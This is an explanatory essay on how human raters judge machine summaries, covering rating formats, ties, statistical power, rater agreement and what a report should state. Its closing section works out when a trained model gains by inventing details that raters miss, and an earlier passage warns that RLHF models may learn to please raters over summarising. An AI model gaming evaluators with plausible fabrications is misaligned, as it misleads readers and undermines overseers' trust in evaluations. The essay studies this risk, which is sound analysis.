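A rater who scores summaries one at a time needs a stable idea of what a 4 or a 5 means. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had crowdworkers score the accuracy of news summaries from 1 to 5. A week later, they asked 43 raters to repeat their work without advance notice. On average, a score changed by 0.92 points, while the average scores of the four systems they tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles differed by at most 0.16 points. Averaging over many summaries removes much of this noise but requires many judgments.

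Comparisons don't require a stable scale. Tang and colleagues also tried best-worst scaling, in which a rater sees several summaries of the same article and picks the best and the worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that this is efficient. If a rater picks A as the best of four summaries and D as the worst, those two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

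The table compares scales with rankings. The results for coherence and repetition come from Steen and Markert, whose raters either used a 7-point scale or ranked five summaries without ties. The results for accuracy come from Tang and colleagues. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Stability is the correlation between the systems' scores from one half of the judgments and their scores from the other half.

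| Quality judged | Agreement, scale | Agreement, ranking | Stability, scale | Stability, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy, XSum | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The two teams give opposite advice for comparing similar summaries. Steen and Markert suggest using a scale, because most of their summaries had no repetition and raters had to rank them arbitrarily. Tang and colleagues recommend rankings, because their raters gave most CNN and Daily Mail summaries a 4 or a 5, and only a forced choice separated them. Both could be right, since a ranking can bring out a slight difference but only adds noise when there is none. Best-worst scaling also doesn't make raters put the middle summaries in order.

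Results from outside summarisation mostly favour comparisons over ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), at least four of five raters agreed on 65.6% of image pairs when they compared the images directly, but on only 52.7% when the researchers inferred their preferences from 1-to-5 ratings. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows mathematically that a fine-grained ranking takes far fewer comparisons than ratings, because a rating separates two items only if the rater's cutoff between two scores falls between them.

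However, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studied AI judges, warns that comparisons can make trivial differences in tone or style look important. Comparisons can also be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

The formats can also give different results for the same texts. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both 1-to-7 scores and pairwise choices for chatbot answers. When the higher-scored answer was treated as the preferred one, scores and choices gave the same result on only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, but on 14.2% of pairs the two formats produced opposite winners. If a tie against a winner counts as half a match, scores and choices matched 63% of the time. By the same rule, one rater's choice matched the majority choice of three other raters 62.7% of the time,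 so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the rater.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers by the same chatbot. When people compared the selected answers side by side with a fixed opponent's, the reward model trained on scores raised the chatbot's win rate by 5.3 points and the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2. When people scored the answers separately, the large advantage of training on choices disappeared. The gains were 5 points for the model trained on scores and 4.3 for the one trained on choices, a difference too small to mean much on 553 instructions.

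OpenAI's summarisers also learned from people's choices between summaries, then won a test based on the same kind of choice. The researchers also collected Likert scores for summaries of the Reddit posts, and these favoured the RLHF models too.

### Ties and forced choices

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of summaries. They prefer the model's summary in 40, the opponent's in 35, and have no preference in 25. The model's win rate is

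- 40 / 100 = 40% if ties count as non-wins,
- 40 / 75 = 53.3% if the researchers drop them, and
- (40 + 12.5) / 100 = 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

The model won more often than it lost, but a reader who sees only "40%" will probably assume the opposite. Dropping ties can also mislead. A model with 7 wins, 3 losses and 90 ties would have a 70% win rate, although raters could hardly tell its summaries from the opponent's. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

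They can also remove the tie option. If undecided raters then choose at random, the model in the first example will win about 52.5% of the time. If they all choose the longer summary, and the model's is always longer, it will win 65% of the time.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each chatbot answer from 1 to 5, then had to choose between two answers unless they rejected both as invalid. The forced choice was meant to make raters look harder at small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. A forced choice therefore captures some real preferences that a 5-point scale misses, but for the rest of these pairs it mostly records noise. Asking raters how strong their preference is, as OpenAI did with its nine-point scale, helps distinguish real preferences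 from noise.

Combining several raters' votes changes the number of ties again. In *SCURank* (2026), three crowdworkers compare each pair of news summaries, and a summary needs two votes to win. If each rater independently picked the model 40% of the time, its opponent 35%, and a tie 25%, the model would get at least two votes on 35% of items and the opponent on 28%, leaving 37% without a winner. Excluding those items would give the model a win rate of 55.5%, compared with 53.3% for individual votes excluding ties.

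### Which summary comes first?

The order of presentation can also affect the result. Wang and colleagues' raters preferred the second answer on 41.6% of items and the first on 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters may have remembered the second answer more vividly because they had just read it. The separate helpfulness scores favoured the second answer by a similar margin, but raters gave them while looking at both answers, so the scores don't show which explanation is right.

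If position caused the whole difference, a model whose answers always came second would win 53.3% of decided comparisons against an equally good opponent. Shuffling the order, as *SCURank* does, stops position bias from favouring either system. Position can still influence individual choices, so some noise remains.

### One verdict or several scores?

Steen and Markert's raters gave BART, a model fine-tuned on news summaries, 5.25 out of 7 for coherence and the reference summaries 4.33. For avoiding repetition, the references scored 6.14 and BART 5.85, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher could therefore have concluded that the model beat human writers by asking only about coherence, but not by asking only about repetition. Similarly, in the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, human summaries won the overall ranking but lost to GPT and Claude on coherence.

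Separate scores for each quality show where a system is better, but choosing a winner requires deciding how much each quality matters. Suppose one summary scores 6 for coverage and 4 for accuracy, and another scores 4 and 5. The first has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. If accuracy counts three times as much as coverage, the second wins, 4.75 to 4.5. When raters give an overall verdict, they do this weighing themselves, and nobody knows what weights they used.

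### Four ways to judge the same summaries

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the result depends on what raters see. For each of four methods, three crowdworkers judged each of 12 systems' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. The agreement figures are again Krippendorff's alpha.

| Method | What raters see with the summary | What they judge | Agreement |
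|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | Nothing | How good it seems as a summary of a longer news article (1–5) | 0.35 |
| Source only | The article | Whether it has all and only the important points (1–5) | 0.22 |
| Reference only | The reference summary | How similar the information is (1–5) | 0.27 |
| Unit checking | The reference and a list of facts from it | Whether each fact appears in the summary (yes or no) | 0.76 |

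The figure for unit checking comes from a larger collection of about 22,000 judged summaries by 28 systems, covering news articles and dialogues. The researchers spent about 150 hours splitting the reference summaries into short factual units. Crowdworkers then had to look for only one fact at a time, which probably explains why they agreed so much more often.

One of the articles is about a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Chelsea's Oscar. The reference summary contains nine units. The table shows which of them appear in the summary by BRIO, one of the 12 systems.

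| Unit from the reference summary | In BRIO's summary? |
|---|---|
| Chelsea didn't get a penalty | Yes |
| Ospina clashed with Oscar | Yes |
| Ospina clattered Oscar | Yes |
| Ospina plays for Arsenal | Yes |
| Ospina is a goalkeeper | Yes |
| The clash happened inside the box | No |
| Oscar is Brazilian | Yes |
| Oscar went off at half-time | Yes |
| Didier Drogba replaced him | No |

BRIO's summary contains seven of the nine units, so its score is 7 / 9 = 0.78. GPT-3's summary of the same article scores only 0.33. It reports that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty and perhaps a red card, but this doesn't raise its score because the reference doesn't mention the pundits. The reference also describes the collision twice, as a clash and as a clattering, so a summary that mentions it once gets credit for two units.

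Raters who saw the article gave GPT-3's summary a higher average score than BRIO's (4.00 to 3.33), but raters who saw the reference summary preferred BRIO's (3.66 to 3.33).

Because the basic score only counts matches, a system can raise it by writing more. The researchers therefore multiply the score of any summary that is longer than the reference by

e^((1 − *L*<sub>S</sub> / *L*<sub>R</sub>) / α)

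where *L*<sub>S</sub> and *L*<sub>R</sub> are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For these articles, α is 2. BRIO's summary has 44 words and the reference 29, so the factor is 0.77 and the score falls to 0.60. GPT-3's summary is twice as long as the reference. Its factor is 0.61, which lowers its score to 0.20.

Even this adjustment can change the winner. Across 500 articles, CTRLSum scored highest of the 12 systems before the penalty, and BRIO scored highest after it.

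### What were the raters responding to?

The next table shows how closely the 12 systems' average scores under the four methods correlated with each other and with summary length. The unit scores include the length penalty.

| | Summary alone | Source only | Reference only | Unit checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.93 | – | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Reference only | −0.06 | −0.25 | – | 0.76 |
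| Unit checking | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.76 | – |
| Summary length | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

Judging summaries alone favoured almost the same systems as judging them with the article (correlation 0.93), but scores based on the article had little relation to scores based on the reference. With only 12 systems, a correlation near zero could reflect a moderately positive or negative one, but the gap from 0.93 is too large to be an accident. Correlations across different summaries of the same article are weaker but show the same pattern, at 0.53 between judging the summary alone and judging it with the article, and 0.07 between using the article and using the reference.

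Part of the gap between the source-based scores and the unit scores comes from the length penalty. The researchers chose α so that scores would not depend on length, whereas raters who saw the article strongly favoured systems that wrote more. Before the penalty, the published unit scores of the 12 systems also rise with length (correlation about 0.76), so the two methods would probably have agreed better without it. The penalty doesn't explain the results of the reference-only method, which doesn't use one, although its raters may have marked down long summaries for containing more than the short references did.

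Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also compared BART and BRIO with GPT-3 and T0, which had no special training on these articles:

| Source of summaries | Summary alone (1–5) | Source only (1–5) | Reference only (1–5) | Share of units matched | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 | 66.4 |
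| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 61.6 |
| Reference summaries | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3 comes first when raters judge summaries alone or with the article, and last when they judge them against the reference. Length can't explain its lead over BART, because their summaries have the same average length.

The researchers suspect that raters have general ("prior") preferences about how a summary should read, and that these affect scores even when raters have the article. The correlation of 0.93 doesn't prove this, because a summary full of specific facts may both look good by itself and cover the article well. Raters would then have good reason to give it similar scores with and without the article.

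A small follow-up supports the researchers' explanation better. It covered four raters who had each judged about 20 articles. The scores a rater gave with the article had a correlation of 0.40 with the same rater's scores without it, but only 0.19 with other raters' scores for the same task. Personal taste, or a personal way of using the scale, therefore seems to have mattered more than anything the raters had in common from reading the article. Four raters are too few to show how general this is.

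If this holds generally, it is a problem for RLHF. The GPT-3 version in this experiment was trained partly on outputs that people had rated highly, and Liu, Fabbri and colleagues warn that such models may become good at satisfying raters' general preferences rather than at summarising. The experiment can't separate that effect from GPT-3's other advantages, such as its size.

### Why matching a reference is a different question

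Unit checking measures how much of the content one writer chose for the reference summary a system reproduces, so it measures quality only if the writer chose well. A copy of the reference would match every unit, yet when raters saw the article, they gave the reference summaries the lowest scores of all. OpenAI's researchers found that some CNN and Daily Mail references leave out key points. As with ROUGE, a system that includes those points gets no credit for them and may lose points for the extra length. Unit checking also ignores whether statements that aren't in the reference are true.

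Liu, Fabbri and colleagues accept that the references aren't always the best summaries, but argue that matching them is a well-defined task, on which raters can agree and general preferences have less influence. This is a good argument when the reference sets out what readers need. For example, a hospital could list the facts that every discharge summary must contain and check for them one by one. The argument is much weaker when the references are bullet points from a news website, because high agreement then only means that raters could reliably find the editor's choices.

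### Which form suits which claim?

| Claim | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| Readers prefer A's summaries to B's | Side-by-side choice with the source available, random order, and ties reported |
| A's summaries are good | A scale with a description of what the scores mean |
| A covers more or is more accurate | A separate question about that quality, with the source available |
| A's summaries are easier to read | A question about readability, with the source hidden |
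| A includes the required information | Unit checking against a list written for that purpose |

OpenAI's main claim in 2020 was that people preferred its models' summaries, so it was right to have raters compare summaries side by side with the post available. This comparison did not show how much their preference depended on the post. The raters already wrote their naive interpretations of the summaries before they saw the post, so OpenAI could have asked them for a first choice at that point. If the 6.7B RLHF model had won much less often before raters read the post than after, that would have been good evidence that they preferred its summaries because of how well they summarised the post. A 70% win rate at both points would have been harder to interpret, since raters might have liked the model's style or correctly guessed which summary was more complete.

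## How large must a difference be before it can be trusted?

Suppose raters prefer a model's summary to its opponent's in 55 of 100 comparisons. If the same raters judged summaries of another 100 posts, the count might be 48, and the model would look slightly worse even though it had not changed.

Some of this variation comes from the posts. A model may summarise disputes with landlords well and long family stories badly, so its win rate depends on how many of each are in the test. Raters also make random errors, such as misreading a sentence or choosing inconsistently between two similar summaries. Both effects on the win rate shrink as the number of items grows.

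Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce a bias that raters share. The 96% win rate that OpenAI's researchers distrusted in 2019 came from 1,024 Reddit posts, so chance is unlikely to have changed it by more than a point or two. Another 10,000 posts would have given almost the same result. Only a protocol with different instructions, training or raters could show how much of the win rate came from the raters' preference for copied sentences.

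### The standard error of a win rate

If *n* comparisons are independent and the win rate is *p*, its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model wins 55 of 100 comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 45% to 65%, so the result is compatible with the model being slightly worse than its competitor or much better. Four times as many comparisons would halve the standard error to 2.5 points.

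The formula helps with the main result of OpenAI's 2020 study, for which a reviewer couldn't work out the number of judgments. (Stiennon and colleagues released their evaluation data, so anyone can count them.) Suppose raters had judged only 100 summaries by each model. The standard error of the difference between the 61% and 43% win rates would be

√((0.61 × 0.39 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 100) = 0.07

Even if the evaluation was very small, the gap of 18 points would be 2.6 times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The evaluation was probably larger than that, because Stiennon and colleagues report 73% agreement between its raters, with a standard error of 2 points. Those figures imply roughly 500 comparisons that two raters judged, and there were presumably many more that only one rater judged.

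The 9-point gap between the small and large RLHF models (61% and 70%) is harder to establish, because a study would need about 430 comparisons per model to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

These calculations treat the two win rates as independent. If both models summarise the same posts, a weak reference helps both of them, and the estimated difference between their win rates is more precise than the formula suggests. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues recommend paired tests, which compare models on the same texts, because some texts are much harder to summarise than others (*How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, 2024).

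### How many comparisons are enough?

Researchers usually call a win rate significant at the 5% level if a result at least that far from 50% would occur less than 5% of the time when raters had no real preference. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the real difference is a given size. A common target is 80%.

The required number of comparisons follows from the standard error, which is about 0.5 / √*n* when the win rate is close to 50%. To be significant, the observed win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. If δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, then δ = 2.8 × 0.5 / √*n*, and therefore

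*n* ≈ 1.96 / δ²

The 1.96 here is 1.4 squared and only happens to match the threshold. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the general version of this formula. Lee is an independent researcher, not the Lee who led Google's summarisation experiments. The table shows the results for several win rates.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
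| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 54% | 1,230 | 1,640 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 61% | 162 | 217 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |
| 79% | 23 | 31 |

Because δ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many comparisons. A team that improves its summariser by a point or two at a time will rarely be able to confirm any single improvement with human raters.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 100 comparisons, a win rate has to reach about 60% to be significant. If the true win rate is 55%, a study will reach that threshold roughly one time in six, and its measured margin over 50% will then be at least double the true one.

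A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equally good. Lee argues that inconclusive evaluations often reflect too few judgments, and that researchers should report them as underpowered. For example, a 50% win rate in 100 comparisons has a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 60%, so either model could still be better.

Lee suggests using a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate δ, and then calculating the number of comparisons needed. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 means that about 731 judgments are needed for 90% power. But the standard error of that pilot is 7 points, larger than the 6-point margin itself. The true win rate could easily be 50%, and then no number of judgments would be enough, or 65%, and then about 120 would be. It's safer to decide in advance what difference would matter in practice and collect enough judgments to detect it.

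Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. A team that makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, testing each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result, so readers need to know how many comparisons the team made.

### Three ratings of one post

All of this assumes that the comparisons are independent. If three raters compare the same two summaries of a post, their choices will tend to match because they are reacting to the same texts. The third rater's choice then adds less information than a judgment on a new post would.

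The correlation between two raters' choices on the same item, *r*, measures how much they overlap. With *m* ratings of each item, the effective number of ratings is the total divided by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

If 300 items get three ratings each, and ratings of the same item have a correlation of *r* = 0.4, the 900 ratings carry as much information as 900 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 500 independent ones. They would be equivalent to 900 independent ratings if *r* were 0, and to only 300 if *r* were 1, because the second and third raters would then always repeat the first.

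A correlation of 0.4 between two raters' judgments of the same item is realistic. If *p* is the win rate and *r* is this correlation, the two raters disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). In OpenAI's headline evaluation, the win rate was 61% and raters disagreed 27% of the time, which gives *r* = 0.43.

The same calculation separates the error that comes from the items from the error that comes from the raters. With *N* items, the square of the standard error is

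*p*(1 − *p*) × (*r* / *N* + (1 − *r*) / (*N* × *m*))

The first term in the brackets is the random variation from the choice of posts, and only more posts can reduce it. The second term is the raters' random error, which more posts or more ratings per post will reduce. In the example, the first term is twice as large as the second. Even with unlimited raters, those 300 posts would give no more precision than 300 / 0.4 = 750 independent comparisons, whereas 900 posts judged once each would give the precision of 900.

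A fixed budget gives the most precise estimate of a win rate when each item gets one rating. Researchers still need several ratings on some items to measure how often raters agree.

Ratings by the same person can also be correlated, because that person may generally like one system's style. Suppose ten raters each make 100 comparisons and the correlation within a rater's work is 0.02. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so the 1,000 comparisons provide only as much information as about 336 independent ones. The remedy in this case is to use more raters.

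If a shared bias gives every pair of judgments in a study the same small correlation *r*, the effective number of judgments can't exceed 1 / *r*, however many people take part. With *r* = 0.001, the limit is 1,000, so no study could reach the 1,050 effective judgments needed for 90% power to detect a win rate of 55%.

Allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors for votes on Chatbot Arena, because visitors to that site hardly ever vote on the same prompt. Lee takes this result to mean that correlation matters little in practice, but it doesn't apply to a study in which three raters judge every post.

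Researchers can use the bootstrap to avoid estimating *r*. They draw items at random from their own data, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, and then recompute the win rate. After they repeat this a thousand times, the spread of the win rates shows the uncertainty. Drawing each item with all of its ratings accounts for the overlap between raters. Drawing raters instead, each with all of their ratings, shows how much the win rate depends on who took part.

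### Random error pulls a win rate towards 50%

Rater error makes a win rate less precise and moves it towards 50%. A rater who chose at random would give every system a win rate of 50%, and one who sometimes makes mistakes will produce a win rate between 50% and the true one.

To estimate the size of this effect, assume that each item has one right answer, that all raters are equally likely to find it on every item, and that they make their mistakes independently. If each rater is right with probability *q*, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

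agreement rate = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

An agreement rate of 73% gives *q* = 0.84. Suppose the RLHF model's summary really is better on 66 of 100 posts. Raters recognise this on 84% of the 66, which gives the model about 55.4 wins. On the other 34 posts, they wrongly choose the model's summary 16% of the time, which adds about 5.4 more. The observed win rate is then about 61%, the same as for OpenAI's small RLHF model.

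In general, the distance from 50% shrinks by the factor 2*q* − 1, here 0.68, and dividing by that factor reverses the effect:

| Model in OpenAI's 2020 study | Observed win rate | Corrected for random error |
|---|---|---|
| 13B supervised baseline | 43% | 40% |
| 1.3B RLHF model | 61% | 66% |
| 6.7B RLHF model | 70% | 79% |

The correction doesn't make the evidence any stronger, because the standard errors grow by the same proportion as the margins. Because rater error shrinks the margins to 68% of their true size, the researchers need about 2.2 times as many comparisons as they would with perfect raters.

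### Does this model of error fit the data?

In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. If raters are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, this implies that each was right 83% of the time. A majority of three such raters would be right 92% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them make the same mistake. If the researchers were also right 83% of the time, the majority would match a researcher's choice on 78% of items, close to the 77% the researchers measured.

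That is a good match, but other models also come close. Suppose there is no right answer, and readers almost all prefer the same summary on some posts but split nearly evenly on others. If these splits follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for how a proportion varies) and the average agreement rate is again 72%, a majority of three raters would match a researcher about 75% of the time. The published figure has no standard error, so we can't tell whether 78% or 75% is the better prediction. The figure is evidence against an extreme version in which raters are unanimous on some posts and choose at random on all the others, because agreement would then have stayed at 72% after taking a majority.

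The correction only makes sense if each comparison has a right answer. If readers really do prefer different summaries, as they did for the wedding-dress post, the minority hasn't made an error. The 61% then needs no correction, because it is how often a reader like these would prefer the model's summary.

The assumption that raters are equally likely to err on every item is certainly false. If they were right 84% of the time on every item, no system could have a win rate above 84%, but such win rates do occur. In the 2020 study, raters' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the rater and the pair. If agreement had been at one of these extremes throughout the evaluation, the corrected win rate would be 70% or 63% instead of 66%.

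Raters' shared mistakes cause the most trouble. If all raters tend to favour the longer summary, they agree more often and so look more accurate, and the correction then pushes the win rate further toward their bias. Researchers should therefore report the observed win rate and give the corrected one, if at all, as a rough indication of how much noise may have reduced the measured difference.

### Harsh raters and lenient ones

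Some biases are specific to individual raters. A harsh rater gives every summary a low score, and a cautious one stays near the middle of the scale. Harshness doesn't affect comparisons, because a rater who takes two points off both summaries still prefers the same one. With Likert scores, harshness can distort the ranking of systems if harsh raters judge one system more often than another.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a method from educational testing to the scores that OpenAI's raters gave to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including the reference summaries and the first three sentences of each article. Raters who scored the same summary often differed. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from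 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

The method estimates each rater's harshness along with the quality of the summaries. For each step on the scale, say from 4 to 5, the log-odds of the higher score are

quality of the summary − difficulty of the question − harshness of the rater − height of the step for that rater

The last term accounts for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. One rater stood out for scoring harshly and staying near the middle of the scale, and three were consistently lenient.

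In the raw averages, T5 scored higher than all of OpenAI's models. After the adjustment, the two main RLHF models scored higher than both T5 and the human references. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresent how the models compare.

If this held up, it would change one of the main findings of the 2020 study, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Most raters who took on an article scored all 19 summaries of it, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. The small RLHF model's average overall score was also more than a point below T5's, which is a large gap for differences in harshness to explain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system because they couldn't estimate a joint one. Each fit may have its own zero point, in which case the results don't show which system is better. The analysis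 is a proof of concept, as they say themselves. The method is useful for finding raters whose scores need a second look.

### Why some studies need 50 judgments and others thousands

Published advice on sample size seems contradictory. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues studied how large a test must be to detect a difference of a given size. Lee cites them among researchers who warn that human evaluations are often too small. But Shaib and colleagues conclude that 50 items are enough to establish which of two summarisers people prefer.

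Shaib and colleagues hired freelancers to rank summaries of 100 articles from each of three news collections. The summaries came from GPT-4, FlanT5 (a model from Google) and StableLM (an openly available model). On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, one model won 79% of the comparisons in two of the three pairs. In the third pair, the freelancers preferred StableLM to FlanT5 only 54% of the time. The researchers then repeatedly drew samples of 25 and 50 from the 100 articles and checked whether the same model still won. They report that with 50 articles the winner never changed.

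This matches the formula for a win rate of 79%, where about 23 comparisons give 80% power. A win rate of 54% would need about 1,230. The 95% interval for that pair runs from 44% to 64%, so even the full set of 100 articles doesn't establish which model people prefer. Drawing smaller samples from those 100 can only show whether they agree with the full set, which may itself be wrong. The reported stability is also odd, because if the samples are random, about a quarter of those with 50 articles should favour FlanT5.

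When the freelancers imagined that they were monitoring the news for important world events, StableLM's win rate against FlanT5 fell from 54% to 47%. With 100 articles, a shift of 7 points could easily be noise, though Shaib and colleagues treat it as a reversal of preference.

Lee's data also contain more large differences than the paper's warnings suggest. Among 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes each, the median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 votes to detect with 90% power. Six pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and the median pair among those six required about 500 votes. The 34 pairs may not be typical, because Lee thinks pairs with a clear winner attract more votes.

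Advice on how many comparisons to collect conflicts mainly because the differences being measured vary in size. Fifty comparisons are enough to distinguish GPT-4 from a much weaker summariser, but not to distinguish two versions of the same model.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, seem to ask for much more, about nine raters per item, but they were measuring something else. They had 94 people rate chatbots' answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100, either as text or read aloud, with eight to ten ratings for each answer. The reliability of one person's rating of a text was 0.24, where 1 would mean that the ratings reflected only differences between the answers. Averaging *m* ratings raises reliability to

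*m* × 0.24 / (1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.24)

which gives 0.56 for four raters and 0.74 for nine. Broukhim and colleagues call the first level moderate and the second nearly good.

Researchers need reliable verdicts on individual answers to know which answer to a particular prompt is better, for instance when training a reward model or checking an AI judge against a trusted label. A win rate doesn't require that reliability, because errors average out across posts. One unreliable rating on each of 1,000 posts can still show clearly which summariser people prefer.

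Even for a single item, the number of raters needed depends on how close the answers are. Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o score the answers that people rated, then sorted the prompts by the difference between its two scores. Where the difference was largest, a single person's rating matched the whole panel's verdict on 76% to 78% of prompts. Where it was smallest, the rating matched on 49% to 52%, no better than guessing. They suggest using two raters for clear cases and three for the rest, which would save about a third of the cost of rating the clear ones. The study covers chatbots' answers, so the exact numbers may not apply to summaries.

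### Do the results repeat?

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the same researchers repeated their study with new items. It doesn't measure how much the result would change with other researchers, who would use their own raters and interpret the instructions in their own way, so they would have to repeat the study to find out.

Published human evaluations are difficult to repeat. ReproHum, a project to repeat such evaluations of language systems, first had to find studies that it could repeat. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the search, and its subtitle includes the word "impossibility" in reference to assessing whether earlier human evaluations were reproducible. A study that nobody can repeat may still be right, but readers have to trust its protocol.

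The 2020 summarisation result has some independent support. In Google's two experiments, with newly trained models and different raters, the RLHF model beat the supervised baseline 73% and 74% of the time, close to the Bradley-Terry estimate of 76% for OpenAI's larger RLHF model. The close match is partly luck because the models differed, but the results are decent evidence that the method works outside OpenAI. They don't test OpenAI's measurement, which would require new raters to judge the original summaries under the original instructions.

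In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers for 20 details that somebody repeating the study might need. The papers came from major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, and all of them used people to judge long machine-written texts. For some of these details, the table gives the share of papers that reported them.

| Detail | Share of papers |
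|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines given to raters | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

More than half of the papers reported seven details or fewer, and none reported all 20. Mei and colleagues gave credit for even a brief mention of a detail, so the real gaps are larger. But some details don't apply to every study. For instance, agreement rates matter less when raters settle disagreements by discussion.

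Among papers that gave the numbers, the median study had 170 samples and three raters. With 170 independent comparisons, a study has 80% power only if the true win rate is about 61% or more. Many of the studies used rating scales instead of comparisons, so this calculation doesn't apply to them directly, but it suggests that a typical human evaluation can confirm a gain as large as that of OpenAI's small RLHF model but not one much smaller.

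Even Mei and colleagues, who study reporting, give inconsistent figures for their own coders' agreement. A passage they offer as a model for others puts agreement on yes-or-no questions at 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, while their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Both sets of figures are based on only five papers. These problems don't change the overall findings, because a few disputed codes wouldn't close gaps as wide as those between 98%, 46% and 0%.

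### What a report must state

Mei and colleagues recommend a short passage that covers the essential details. For a win rate, readers need at least the following to judge how far to trust it:

- the source of the items, how the researchers chose them, and how many there were
- the number of raters, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and whether they had any connection to the project or had supplied its training data
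- the exact question and instructions, and what the raters could see
- the opponent, and the average length of both systems' summaries
- the number of ratings per item and per rater
- wins, losses and ties as counts, for every comparison the researchers ran
- an interval that allows for repeated ratings of the same item, with a note on how they calculated it
- the agreement rate, and which items it covers
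- the smallest difference that the study could reliably have detected

An evaluation can be reported fully in one short paragraph, as in this invented example: "We drew 600 Reddit posts at random from the test set. Twenty-four freelancers, none of whom had supplied training data, each compared summaries of 50 posts, so that every post received two judgments. They saw each post with its two summaries in random order and answered the question 'Which is the better summary?' Our model's summaries averaged 36 tokens and the supervised baseline's 34. Our model won 648 judgments, lost 432 and tied 120, a win rate of 59% with ties counted as half (95% interval 56% to 62%, from resampling posts). Raters agreed on 72% of the posts where neither was undecided. We chose the number of posts to have 80% power to detect a win rate of 55%. We ran no other comparisons. The instructions are in the appendix."

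## Do higher preference scores mean more accurate summaries?

A larger study measures raters' preferences more precisely, but it can't reveal an error that none of the raters noticed. Raters can judge fluency and detail quickly, but they have to check each statement against the source to judge accuracy. Training on their choices may therefore improve fluency and detail more than accuracy.

Suppose a model summarises the invented post about the deposit as "Landlord has kept my deposit for three months and won't answer. Is small claims court worth it?" The student moved out two months ago, so "three" is wrong, but a rater who misses the mistake may like the summary better for being specific. Let *g* be the amount that an unnoticed invention adds to a summary's score, *l* the amount that a noticed one costs, and *d* the share of inventions that raters notice. On average, inventing a detail pays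 if

(1 − *d*) × *g* > *d* × *l*, or equivalently *d* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

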